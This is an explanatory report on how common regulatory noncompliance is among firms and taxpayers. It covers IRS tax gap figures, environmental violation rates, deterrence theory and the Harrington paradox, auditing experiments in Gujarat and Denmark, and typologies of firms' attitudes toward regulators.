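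The study is useful because public bodies such as city water departments have no shareholders and make no profit. If they break pollution and safety rules about as often as firms do, or slightly more often, the profit motive is not needed to explain most of these violations. A tight budget or a disorganised office may cause either a public body or a firm to miss a water test.

### Tax, measured in money

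The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) measures tax compliance by the "gross tax gap", the difference between what people and firms owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. Its latest estimate, published in October 2024, put the gap at $696 billion for the 2022 tax year. Of this, $539 billion was tax that taxpayers understated on returns they filed on time, $94 billion was tax they reported but did not pay on time, and $63 billion was tax owed on returns they did not file on time. Taxpayers voluntarily paid about 85 per cent of their tax on time. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that an update covering 2023 was due in autumn 2025 and that the IRS still lists it as delayed.

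| Tax | Gross gap, 2022 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | $514 billion | 74% |
| Employment taxes | $127 billion | 18% |
| Corporate income tax | $50 billion | 7% |
| Estate tax | $5 billion | 1% |

Companies look far more law-abiding than people in this comparison partly because many American businesses are not corporations, and their owners pay tax on the profits through their personal returns. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, 74 per cent of the individual gap is underreported income, and most of that is business income. Those proportions imply that unreported business income costs at least $190 billion in individual tax, nearly four times the whole corporate gap. For wages, which employers also report to the IRS, Johnson gives an accuracy of 99 per cent. Taxpayers misreport about 55 per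 cent of income that others report little or not at all, such as some of what sole traders, farmers and landlords earn.

The $50 billion corporate figure also rests on weaker evidence. The IRS audited a statistical sample of individual returns for 2014 to 2016 and adjusted the results to fit the 2022 filings. It acknowledges that its estimate for large corporations is one of the few not based on compliance data for the years in question. The corporate figure therefore does not come from a random audit of companies, and it is a weak measure of how honest they are.

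The 85 per cent figure is of limited use for tracking trends in voluntary compliance, because the figures after 2014–2016 are projections from the audits of those years. Voluntary compliance appears to have held steady since then, but the projections assume no change in taxpayers' behaviour, so they would not show whether taxpayers had become more or less honest. The projected share of tax eventually paid fell from 87.0 to 86.3 per cent for 2021. The IRS attributed this in 2023 to a change in the types of income and how taxpayers' income was reported.

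Auditors also miss some violations, so the IRS adds an estimate of what they failed to find. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out that the IRS does not know whether this estimate is too high or too low.

The tax gap measures the share of tax that goes unpaid, not the share of taxpayers who cheat. A gap of 15 per cent would arise if every taxpayer paid 85 per cent of the bill, or if taxpayers who owe 15 per cent of all tax paid nothing and everybody else paid in full. The tax gap is therefore not comparable with EPA's 34 per cent or the dischargers' 75 per cent.

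### One violation in many chances

The share of firms with at least one violation depends heavily on how many chances each firm has to commit one. Suppose that a plant must meet n separate limits and that it breaks each of them in a given year with probability q. It meets any one limit with probability 1 − q. If the limits are independent, it meets all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and so

chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

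A plant that has a 99.5 per cent chance of meeting each of its 200 limits in a year has a 37 per cent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of a clean year and a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. An equally careful plant would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one violation with 10 limits and a 92 per cent chance with 500.

Independence means that breaking one limit makes a plant neither more nor less likely to break another. Violations at real plants are not independent, since a failed pump or a careless manager can cause several at once. An average of one violation per plant per year could therefore come from anywhere between 0.5 and 100 per cent of plants. If a plant that broke one limit always broke them all, 0.5 per cent of plants would have 200 violations each in a year. If no two violations ever fell on the same plant, every plant would have exactly one.

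There is evidence that violations cluster. In Konisky and Teodoro's data, a power plant or hospital that was out of compliance one year was about 52 percentage points more likely to be out of compliance the next year than an otherwise similar facility that had complied. Some of this is a single unresolved problem that continues from one year into the next. Even so, the formula probably overstates how many firms have a violation at a given failure rate, because some firms have several.

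A high rate of violators can coexist with careful conduct. Suppose a major discharger has ten limits and reports on each every month, which gives it 120 chances a year to violate one. If 75 per cent of such dischargers have at least one violation a year and the chances are independent, each discharger meets its limits 98.9 per cent of the time. An environmental group could correctly cite the first percentage, and an industry association the second.

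A study of building sites in North Carolina in 1993 found a similar gap through inspections rather than a formula. Researchers checked whether developers had installed the measures the state required to stop soil washing away. Giles reports that developers had installed 73 per cent of the measures, but only 36 per cent of sites fully complied.

Some estimates count whole companies rather than individual sites. Giles estimates that at least 70 per cent of the 25 biggest American coal-power companies were in serious violation of the Clean Air Act, because EPA or the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued 18 of them for upgrading old plants without fitting modern pollution controls. Nine of the ten largest cement makers signed enforcement agreements with EPA over the same Act. These companies each own many plants. If every plant independently has a 22 per cent chance of a serious violation,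 the 2014 rate among major water dischargers, a company with ten plants has a 92 per cent chance of at least one. A lawsuit or settlement does not prove a violation, but the coal cases were serious enough that several power companies spent more than $1 billion each to comply after litigation.

### Whether serious violations are the norm

Most legal scholars who study compliance think regulators underestimate noncompliance. *Building Better Compliance*, by Coglianese, quotes Daniel Farber, who calls the gap between environmental law and what firms do "slippage" and considers it so common that nobody notices it any more. Coglianese says the nearest thing to a golden rule in the study of regulation is that noncompliance is common in every field and country. Giles makes the stronger claim that in nearly all environmental programmes with data, at least a quarter of facilities commit significant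 violations.

The opposing view is that most firms mostly obey and a few cause the trouble. Chester Bowles's 20–75–5 rule turned out to be about motorists, but he held this view of business too. Coglianese found a 1946 newspaper article in which Bowles wrote that the overwhelming majority of manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers had never entered the black market. Black-market trading is a deliberate, hidden violation, so Bowles could be right even if Giles is also right that a third of small waste producers in the chemical industry break some rule on how to handle their waste.

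Giles's description of the typical violator is close to "mostly obeys". She writes that some firms ignore environmental rules completely, but more often a firm takes some steps to comply and falls well short. For example, it installs pollution controls but runs them badly, or takes samples in the wrong place. A regulator who deals with such a firm every day might well call it cooperative, even though it counts as a violator.

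Figures can also become broader when they are repeated. The 75 per cent is the share of major water dischargers, including cities, that reported at least one violation of any size. In *Building Better Compliance*, Coglianese reports it as a figure for major dischargers. In a later article for the Cato Institute, he turns it into an estimate that perhaps 75 per cent of all major polluters violate their environmental requirements every year, and suggests that noncompliance with some or even many regulations might be "the norm rather than the exception". The later article omits that the figure covers only water dischargers and that less than a third as many were in significant noncompliance.

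Differences of unit do not settle the whole dispute, because a fifth to a quarter of major dischargers in significant noncompliance is a lot. Significant noncompliance can mean repeated failure to monitor or report as well as a large illegal discharge. Giles defends counting monitoring and reporting failures because a utility that skips a water test cannot know whether the water is safe, and a GAO review found that drinking water systems with monitoring violations were more likely to have violated health standards. In the state reports for 2016, 34 per cent of public water systems had some violation and 8 per cent had broken a health standard. But audits have repeatedly found that states leave many violations out of their reports, including about a quarter to a half of health violations.

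How a violation is defined can change the measured violation rate as much as firms' behaviour does. States inspect about 45 per cent of facilities with underground fuel and chemical tanks each year. About 28 per cent of the inspected facilities had significant violations by EPA's old measure, and about 50 per cent by a newer, more complete one.

Coal-power companies provide the strongest evidence that firms have no single compliance rate. Under the Acid Rain Program, which limits their sulphur dioxide emissions, fewer than 2 per cent of sources were out of compliance, and EPA has data on nearly all sources. Compliance with a later rule on mercury was similarly good. Yet most of the largest of these companies faced lawsuits for ignoring the rule on upgraded plants. Giles concludes that the design of a rule decides how many firms obey it, whatever the industry. Design was not the only cause,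 since cheap gas and better technology also made the mercury rule far less costly to meet than EPA had expected. Still, the companies' goals were the same under each rule, while their violation rate ranged from almost nothing to more than two thirds.

On this evidence, most large dischargers break some rule in a typical year. The evidence does not show that most regulated firms are in serious violation at any one time, although under particular rules most of them have been. Inspection counts also don't measure how many firms hide what they do. The securities fraud estimates by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in the previous section, come closer to measuring that.

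### Firms the regulator does not know exist

Random inspections, near-complete reports and audits of filed returns all start from a list of firms, so they miss any firm that never applied for a permit. The invented industry from the opening section had 10,000 firms, 3,000 of them in violation, a rate of 30 per cent. If another 2,000 firms had failed to register as required, they would be violators too, and the true rate would be 5,000 in 12,000, or 42 per cent. Even a perfectly random sample from the register would still give a rate of 30 per cent.

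In 2005 EPA's inspector general estimated that federal environmental programmes covered about 41 million entities and concluded that EPA knew little about the smaller ones. In six programmes that the office studied closely, the number of entities had grown by 35 per cent in four years. EPA counts about 375,000 firms that produce small or very small quantities of hazardous waste, but Giles reports that the agency does not know the real number and that nobody has ever inspected a significant share of them. EPA has often caught firms that understated their waste to qualify for the lighter rules on small producers. Because these firms are listed as small producers, a random sample of large producers would miss them.

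Many firms missing from regulators' lists are probably not hiding. Federal rules on preventing oil spills apply to more than 460,000 facilities that store oil, including farms. In 2008 EPA admitted that it did not know how many complied, and thought it possible that no farms did. Many farmers may never have heard of the rules, in which case they were not evading them.

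## What firms do when violations are hard to detect

A firm that knows the rules can weigh the risk of breaking them, unlike a farmer who has never heard of the oil-spill rules. The firm may also have some idea of how rarely anyone checks. The standard economic theory of what such a firm will do goes back to a 1968 article on crime by Gary Becker. The theory treats breaking a rule as a gamble in which the firm saves the cost of complying but risks a penalty.

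Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a review of research on environmental enforcement, sets out when the gamble pays. Let c be the cost of complying, p the probability that the regulator catches a violation, and F the penalty. A firm that cares only about profit, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, complies if and only if

c ≤ p × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, the average amount a violator would pay if it took the same gamble many times.

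Suppose a factory must spend $50,000 a year to run a filter. Inspectors visit one factory in ten each year, always notice when a filter is off, and fine the owner $20,000. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000 a year, so the factory gains $48,000 a year on average by breaking the rule. Even if inspectors came every year, it would still gain $30,000 after paying the fine. At the current rate of inspection, the fine would have to reach $500,000 before an owner who cared only about money turned the filter on.

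Fines are rarely high enough to make up for a low chance of detection. Heyes points out that courts and legislators are wary of very large fines because inspectors sometimes penalise innocent firms, and that no firm can pay more than it owns. Some large American companies have moved their most hazardous work into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits what a regulator or court can collect.

Firms also differ in what compliance costs them. The compliance rate in an industry is then the share of firms whose cost is below the expected penalty. If costs in a hypothetical industry are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, an expected penalty of $2,000 means that 2 per cent of firms comply. If the agency inspects half the firms each year and raises the fine to $100,000, the expected penalty is $50,000 and half the firms comply, although the owners and their motives are the same.

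### The Harrington paradox

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described a pattern in American pollution control that seemed to contradict this theory. Regulators seldom checked most sources of pollution, and in most states they seldom penalized the violations they found, yet they believed that the sources were complying much of the time. Other economists named this the Harrington paradox. The factory in the example would fit the pattern if its owner ran the filter anyway.

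Heyes considers several explanations for why firms comply. Some managers may want to protect the environment, though he doubts that many firms run this way would survive competition from less scrupulous ones. Others may overestimate their chance of being caught, as many taxpayers do, but he found no good survey evidence of this among firms.

A violation may also cost more than the fine. Heyes cites an estimate by Badrinath and Bolster that damage to the firm's reputation makes up 86 per cent of the penalty for an environmental prosecution in the United States. If that held for the factory, its $20,000 fine would be 14 per cent of a total loss of about $143,000. The expected penalty would rise from $2,000 to about $14,300, still far below the $50,000 cost of the filter. Reputation could therefore explain why firms with moderate compliance costs comply, but not why this factory would.

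*Regulatory dealing*, by Heyes and Rickman, offers an explanation that makes firms' compliance look less impressive. An agency often deals with the same company at several plants or under several laws. It may overlook violations at one plant in return for better compliance at another than it could otherwise enforce. Someone who looked only at the second plant would see no reason for the firm to comply.

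### Getting off the bad list

Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat firms differently according to their records. The agency rarely inspects firms in one group, but when it catches one in a violation, it moves that firm to a second group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are higher. The firm can return to the first group only if an inspector finds it complying, so leaving the second group may be worth more to it than avoiding one fine. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage.

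*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, by Cason and Gangadharan, tested the idea in a laboratory. In one set-up, complying costs 200 a period. In the first group, the chance of inspection is 20 per cent and the fine is 50. In the second, the chance is 50 per cent and the fine is 300, and a firm that an inspector finds complying has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the first group.

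A firm that looks only at the current period should never comply, because its expected fine is 10 in the first group and 150 in the second, both less than the 200 it costs to comply. Suppose the firm looks ahead and gives each period's costs 90 per cent of the weight of the previous period's. If it always violates in the second group, it never leaves that group, and its expected total cost is 150 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,500. If it complies in the second group and violates in the first, its expected total cost is 876.6 starting from the second group and 599.3 starting from the first.

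Complying in the second group therefore costs the firm 50 more than violating in the current period, but gives it a 45 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.9) of moving to a position that is cheaper by 277.3. After discounting, that chance is worth about 112 (0.9 × 0.45 × 277.3), so the firm complies even though the deterrence condition fails.

The firm complies only while it is in the second group. Once back in the first group, it violates again until an inspector catches it. Over time it spends 69 per cent of its periods in the first group, so it complies only 31 per cent of the time. Because the regulator inspects the second group more often, inspectors dealing with many such firms would find compliance in 53 per cent of all inspections. A regulator that took this figure for the compliance rate would overstate it by more than 20 points, even though no firm had hidden anything from an inspector.

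In the model, only firms whose costs are below the expected fine in the first group, which is just 10 here, always comply. Firms with much higher costs than the one in this example never comply. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs, and may not hold without those assumptions.

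In the experiment, 114 Purdue University students each made 61 choices between complying and violating, for money. Cason and Gangadharan varied the cost of complying and the chance that an inspected complier would leave the second group. The table shows the share of second-group choices that were violations.

| Cost of complying | Predicted, 10% chance of leaving | Observed | Predicted, 90% chance of leaving | Observed |
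|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 100% | 49% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 64% |

The row for a cost of 200 is the cleanest test, because its two conditions differ only in the chance of leaving. A better chance lowered violations from 49 to 37 per cent. Harrington predicted a fall, but a much larger one, from 100 per cent to zero.

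The students followed their incentives loosely. In the first group, complying was the better choice only when it cost 7, and students still violated about one time in six in that condition. In the other conditions, where violating paid more, they complied in 7 to 27 per cent of choices. No student always complied or always violated. Cason and Gangadharan reproduced all the violation rates to within 14 percentage points with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when the mistakes are expensive. Risk aversion did not help explain the results.

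Students playing for about $13 are poor substitutes for companies with legal departments, so the experiment is better evidence about the theory than about firms. It suggests that even people who respond to incentives do not switch from honesty to cheating at a fixed point. There is some evidence outside the laboratory that agencies sort firms as Harrington supposed. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's finding that American paper mills caught in a violation were inspected more often for the next quarter or two.

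### Whether compliance was ever that high

All these explanations assume that firms comply at high rates despite lax enforcement, which Nyborg and Telle (2004) doubted in *A dissolving paradox*. They traced the citations for this claim and found that several theoretical papers relied only on Harrington's article or on his sources. Harrington had drawn on American studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and his main source contained evidence of widespread violations. Two other studies cited as evidence of lax enforcement reported violation rates that were often far above 50 per cent.

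Harrington had written only that sources were "thought to be in compliance". Heyes, who took the paradox more seriously, warns against official rates for the same reason. When an agency reports that 70 per cent of firms comply, it means only that inspectors have not established violations at those firms. If the agency cut its inspections, it would find fewer violations and its published compliance rate would rise.

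Nyborg and Telle then studied Norway, where most manufacturers need a pollution permit and a national agency checks that they comply. At first sight, Norway fits the paradox. Among permit holders required to self-report, the agency inspected each one every 27 months on average. It considered prosecution after only about 3 per cent of inspections, yet it seldom found a serious violation that persisted.

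The details fit the paradox much less well. Between 1997 and 2002 inspectors found violations in about 79 per cent of inspections and at 93 per cent of the firms they inspected. Most were minor, often faults in a firm's internal routines for monitoring its own pollution. Inspectors recorded major violations in 12 per cent of inspections and at 21 per cent of firms. The inspections were not a random sample, because the agency visited suspected violators and riskier plants more often.

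The agency usually began by sending the firm a letter that identified the violation and set a deadline for proof that it had been corrected. If the firm supplied the proof, the agency normally took no further action. Otherwise the firm could face fines, the loss of its permit or prosecution, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. The penalty was therefore almost nothing for minor or brief violations but heavy for serious ones that the firm refused to end. Nyborg and Telle argue that a calculating firm would commit many small violations and few persistent serious ones, as Norwegian firms did.

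Nyborg and Telle's argument is a good reason to distrust the paradox, but it does not show that Norwegian firms were calculating. Well-meaning firms that often made mistakes, and corrected them when told, would leave the same record. Separating the two explanations would take data on compliance costs, which are hard to get. Nyborg and Telle also note that without such data nobody can show that firms comply more than they should. The journal version, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), no longer says that the paradox "dissolves", only that the pattern "seems less paradoxical".

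The Norwegian figures also show that a bad record costs a firm more than fines. Firms had to pay for their own inspections, at up to about 25,000 euros each. When inspectors recommended closer attention, the next visit came about 241 days sooner than for other firms in the same risk class. This resembles Harrington's second group, with the inspection itself as part of the penalty.

### What managers know about penalties

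A firm's decisions depend on what its managers believe p and F to be. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan asked managers of American facilities about a real, publicly announced EPA enforcement case from their own state and industry. *Building Better Compliance* reports that only about 40 per cent had heard of it. Managers also knew of far fewer enforcement actions than EPA had completed. Those who knew most were no more likely than the others to say they had taken steps to improve compliance.

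This is a problem for the theory, because a fine cannot deter a manager who does not know that anyone has paid it. But a manager who has never heard of a particular case may still overestimate the general risk, as Heyes suggests some do.

Data on what firms did give a different result from managers' recollections. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used monthly reports of two common water pollutants from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. They estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. They detected no effect from formal orders and notices without a fine.

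Both findings may be right. Shimshack and Ward studied one industry, and only in states with at least four large mills, where news of a fine probably travels fast. The survey covered several industries. A fine may also have affected compliance through a few people, such as a mill's environmental manager or lawyers, even if the survey respondent did not remember the case.

Compliance was also high among the paper mills, even though regulators penalised few of the violations they detected. In an average month, a little over 2 per cent of the mills were recorded in violation, and 118 of the 217 had no recorded violation in nine years. These figures cover only two pollutants and omit missed paperwork, unlike the previous section's figure of 75 per cent of major dischargers with a violation each year. They also depend entirely on what the mills reported.

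### Hiding from an inspector

A firm can lower p, although the deterrence condition treats it as something the regulator sets. Heyes describes several ways to do this. American inspectors often had to start with remote sensors outside a firm's fence, so a firm could buy more land and put its chimneys further away. A firm could also add redundant outlets that met the rules, making an inspector less likely to find the one that did not. Linder and McBride found evidence that firms changed their operations or brought idle capacity into use to pass inspections.

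A firm that hides its violations spends money on concealment that it could have spent on cleaner equipment. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage concealment, so he recommends fewer but more thorough ones. Livernois and McKenna reached the similar result that when firms report their own pollution, higher penalties for it can increase pollution because the penalties make honest reports more expensive.

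Shimshack and Ward tested whether the mills' monthly reports were accurate. They assumed a mill would report truthfully in a month when an inspector was on site. If mills understated their pollution in other months, reported pollution should rise when an inspector came. They found no significant rise, and no sign that mills had started hiding violations after a fine.

The test could not detect a mill that cleaned up for the visit and polluted afterwards. Mills could do this because inspectors had to discuss the visit with management beforehand. Inspections were also partly predictable, because the agency had to choose plants by neutral criteria such as location and time since the last visit.

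### The same rule with better and worse monitoring

The most direct way to learn how many firms cheat when they can is to change how they are monitored and see what happens. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, which gave auditors a reason not to report violations. For two years, the researchers changed the arrangement for some plants so that auditors had a reason to report accurately, and left it unchanged for the others.

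Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. After the arrangement changed, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants then reduced their pollution.

Of all the evidence here, this experiment comes closest to showing widespread evasion in an ordinary industry. False readings were the norm, and they hid violations from the regulator. But a plant with a false report had not necessarily asked for one, since an auditor who hoped to be hired again had reason to write down a convenient number without being told to. The fall in emissions matters more for the theory. Plants cut pollution once the reports became accurate, so inability to meet the limit was not the only reason they had been exceeding it.

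Norwegian data allow a looser comparison between what firms reported and what inspectors found. Nyborg and Telle had annual self-reports from 304 firms for 1992 to 2000. The agency judged that 57 per cent of the reports and 79 per cent of the inspections showed a violation. Nyborg and Telle say the two figures are not directly comparable, so the 22-point gap does not show what share of firms concealed something. Inspectors went more often to suspected violators. They also looked mainly at routines and equipment, where faults were common and easy to establish, while the reports concentrated on emissions.

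Serious violations appeared in 14 per cent of self-reports and 12 per cent of inspections, which gives little sign that firms concealed them, even though these were the violations they had most reason to hide. Deliberate misreporting was a serious crime in Norway, and every firm required to submit a report did so. Firms there seem to have admitted a good deal, which is hard to reconcile with the reports from Gujarat unless the consequences of lying matter.

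In the United States, many air quality monitors run only one day in six, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. Pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially in cities at risk of failing the federal standard. This shows that somebody was responding to the schedule, but not what share of firms did, because the satellites measured the air over an area and not the smoke from each plant. Zou also found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so part of the improvement may have come from local governments asking people to pollute less on those days.

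The clearest comparison comes from individuals rather than firms. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 people with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of them. Evasion was close to zero for income that an employer or a bank had also reported to the authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. The letters had no effect on declarations of income that employers or banks also reported, since almost all of it was already declared.

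Most Danish income is reported to the tax authority by someone other than the earner, so overall evasion was modest. Much of Danes' honesty depends on this reporting. Americans in the previous section similarly reported wages almost perfectly but left out much of the income that nobody else reports. People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways, but the response to the letters shows that the chance of an audit itself affected what people reported.

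Most of the evidence suggests that the share of firms that cheat when they can depends on how likely they are to be caught and what happens if they are. None of these studies gives a single figure for that share. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that most plants in one system exceeded the limit while their records showed compliance. The evidence from the Norwegian reports and the American paper mills suggests that many firms tell the truth about their violations when lying carries a severe penalty, even though inspectors rarely come.

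A compliance rate describes how firms behave under a given level of monitoring. EPA's random inspections measured violations under the enforcement of the early 2000s, and the same facilities might have complied more with an inspector on site or less with no inspectors. Compliance under the Acid Rain Program was very high, but the program had data on nearly every source, so its record cannot show how the same firms would behave if nobody could check.

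## Attitudes toward regulators: fixed types of firm or changing postures

Economists explain compliance by what a firm stands to gain or lose, so they expect the same firm to behave differently when inspectors come more often. Enforcement officials tend to explain it by character instead. They see most businesses as decent and a few as crooked, and their job as catching the few. In the 20–75–5 rule credited to Chester Bowles, the 5 per cent are the crooked few, and the 75 per cent comply as long as the authorities punish those few.

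If firms come in fixed types, each industry has a roughly stable share of evaders, and researchers could count them. But if a firm's attitude depends on how the regulator treats it, that share changes, and a count from one period may be a poor guide to the next.

### What Bowles wrote about motorists

The rule comes from remarks about wartime motorists in Bowles's 1971 memoir. Before he took charge of national price controls, he oversaw petrol rationing in Connecticut. The police there could hardly enforce the ban on pleasure driving because they could not tell a leisurely outing from a visit to a sick relative.

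*Building Better Compliance* quotes Bowles's impression that "perhaps 2 or 3 percent" of people were inherently dishonest, and that the 75 per cent or so in the middle wanted to be honest but did not want to be suckers.

Later writers roughly doubled the dishonest share and changed the motive of the middle group. In the usual version, this group complies because it expects violations to be punished. Bowles thought these people broke the law to escape the feeling that others were taking advantage of them. On his account, a motorist would care whether his neighbours were getting away with violations, even if the police would never stop him.

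Bowles viewed business more favorably than the rule suggests. He wrote in his memoir that most businessmen understood why price controls mattered and did all they could to make them work. He said in a 1947 newspaper piece that the great majority of the industries he had worked with "played the game squarely". Coglianese points out that wartime patriotism may have raised compliance in those years. Price controllers were also badly placed to judge the black market, since traders hid it from them.

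In his article for the Cato Institute, Coglianese asks what regulators would face if most firms were willing to risk getting caught breaking the rules. His examples include Uber in its early years and some cryptocurrency companies, which are said to have built their business on pushing legal boundaries. These companies are famous because they pushed those boundaries, so their cases, like Volkswagen's, don't show how common such behaviour is. Coglianese has good grounds for rejecting 5 per cent as a measurement of the share of bad firms, but he has no measured figure to replace it.

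Under the rule, only a quarter of the population has a fixed disposition, and the conduct of the other three quarters depends on what the authorities do.

### Sorting firms by motive

In a 1984 essay, Robert Kagan and John Scholz set out three explanations for why firms break rules. Amoral calculators break a rule when it pays, as in Becker's theory. Political citizens are ordinarily inclined to obey but refuse rules they consider arbitrary or unreasonable. Incompetent organisations break rules because they are badly managed. Kagan and Scholz draw on studies of enforcement but do not estimate how many firms belong in each group.

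An inspector can rarely tell which group a firm belongs to from a violation alone. A factory's filter may be switched off because the owner worked out that the electricity cost more than the fine, because the manager thinks the limit makes no sense for a plant on a windy coast, or because the person who used to check the filter left last year. A much larger fine would probably persuade the first firm to comply. It might make the second more stubborn, and it would have no effect on the third until somebody noticed the filter was off.

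Only the amoral calculator has an obvious reason to conceal a violation. A political citizen may prefer to dispute the rule openly, and an incompetent firm has nothing to conceal until it learns of the problem. But people can act on more than one motive, and the same company can look like a different type under different rules. The coal-power companies obeyed the sulphur dioxide limits but faced lawsuits over their upgraded plants, so a theory of fixed types cannot classify them consistently.

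### Fourteen pulp mills

The other well-known typology comes from *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton's study of 14 pulp and paper mills in British Columbia, Washington, Georgia, Australia and New Zealand. They interviewed environmental managers at every mill, regulators about ten of the mills, and activists about six.

They judged how actively managers sought environmental information, how managers responded to regulators, neighbours and activists, and how firmly each mill had built environmental work into its routines, for example through staff training. They could not agree on a single numerical score for each mill, so they sorted the mills into "ideal types", simplified descriptions that a real firm fits more or less closely. From least to most committed, the five types are environmental laggards, reluctant compliers, committed compliers,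 environmental strategists and true believers.

The types differed in how much they polluted. On average, reluctant compliers polluted more than committed compliers, who polluted more than strategists. True believers polluted least on most measures. The correlation between management style and pollution, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.76 for organic waste in the water, 0.66 for chlorinated compounds and 0.55 for suspended solids.

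Kagan and colleagues judged each mill's management before they analysed its pollution data, so the data could not influence their judgement. But they inferred attitudes largely from managers' accounts of what the mill had done, so the "attitude" is partly a record of behaviour. Its link with lower pollution is therefore less surprising than it would be if the managers had only answered questions about their opinions.

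The five types also mostly separate good performance from better, since all the mills, including the less enthusiastic "reluctant compliers", were generally in compliance. At the nine American and Canadian mills where Kagan and colleagues could compare discharges with permits, the average mill released 38 per cent of the organic waste and 36 per cent of the suspended solids that its permit allowed.

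Among the 14 mills they studied, Kagan and colleagues found only one full-blown reluctant complier and no true laggard, which they describe as a firm that is ignorant of its legal duties or systematically evades them. This is weak evidence that laggards are rare, because the mills were not chosen at random. The researchers picked three for their excellent reputation, two because they were average or worse, one because it shared an owner with two others, and eight for their location. Managers also had to agree to take part, and Kagan and colleagues note that laggards are likely to turn social scientists away.

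Even a random sample of 14 mills could have missed the laggards. If 5 per cent of mills were laggards, such a sample would contain none of them 49 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁴). Laggards would have to make up about a fifth of mills before the chance of missing them all fell to one in twenty. The study's results are therefore consistent with no evaders, with Bowles's 2 or 3 per cent, and with the paraphrase's 5.

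### Whether a mill stays the same type

Some of Kagan and colleagues' observations suggest that a mill's type can change. In several cases, a painful and well-publicised clash with a major environmental group had transformed the company's approach to the environment. Money seems to have mattered too, as mills whose parent companies were more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have a more ambitious management style at the end of the decade (correlation 0.62). They described one mill that did not fit any type well as a cross between a reluctant complier and a strategist.

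Ownership could keep a mill's attitude in place as well as change it. Two mills owned by a "corporate raider" were confrontational toward the local community in circumstances where many other mills had worked hard to win local trust. An environmental manager at one of them blamed a corporate philosophy of "come in and take what you can get". The attitude came from head office, so the mill's managers could do little about it, though a new owner might have changed it quickly.

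Firms of different sizes and industries also respond to different pressures. For *Motivating Management* (2005), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries. Deterrence of any kind mattered far more to small and medium-sized firms than to large ones, and most of the chemical firms that worried about their reputation chose to do substantially more than the law required. A small electroplater and a large chemical company might therefore be classed as different types of firm when they differ mainly in who monitors them.

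Still, some differences between firms last, as Konisky and Teodoro found for power plants and hospitals. Kagan and colleagues cite a study of 56 American pulp mills in the early 1980s in which four mills accounted for most of the significant noncompliance. A theory of bad apples predicts such persistence, but persistence alone does not show that character is the cause, because an outdated treatment plant would produce the same record under any manager.

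### Five postures toward an authority

Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian psychologist, asked people how they stand toward an authority instead of sorting them into types. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) explains that the idea came out of research on nursing homes in Australia, the United States and England. The other Braithwaite is the criminologist John, who studied how inspectors and homes dealt with each other.

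People who answer to an authority risk being judged badly by it. According to Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart, in *Taxation Threat, Motivational Postures, and Responsive Regulation*, they respond by placing social distance between themselves and the authority, and by explaining that distance in a way that protects them from its judgement. Such a stance is called a motivational posture. For example, a manager might tell an inspector that the rules were written by people who have never run a nursing home. This protects her good opinion of herself and lets the inspector know that she is keeping him at a distance.

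Braithwaite identified five postures toward regulators. Commitment and capitulation are cooperative, and she groups them as deference. The other three, resistance, disengagement and game playing, are postures of defiance.

Researchers measure these postures with questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with a set of statements for each posture. For example, statements about a moral obligation to pay one's share of tax measure commitment, while statements about whether the tax office controls or supports people measure resistance. Everyone rates all the statements, so each person gets a score on every posture and can score high on several.

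The largest body of evidence concerns tax. In 2000 Braithwaite surveyed a sample of 7,754 Australians, of whom 29 per cent responded.

| Posture | Stance toward the tax authority | Respondents who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Paying tax is right, and the system is broadly fair | 92% |
| Capitulation | The authority is legitimate, and it is best to go along with it | 73% |
| Resistance | The authority is controlling, and people should stand up to it | 55% |
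| Game playing | Tax law is something to navigate to one's own advantage | 13% |
| Disengagement | The authority is best kept at a distance or ignored | 7% |

The shares add up to 240 per cent, so the average respondent held 2.4 postures. If each respondent belonged to a single type, the shares would add up to 100 per cent.

The overlap between commitment and resistance is especially large. Since 92 per cent of respondents held commitment and 55 per cent held resistance, at least 47 per cent must have held both (92 + 55 − 100 = 47). At least 85 per cent of resisters therefore also thought that paying tax was right. By the same reasoning, at least 5 per cent of respondents were both committed and game players.

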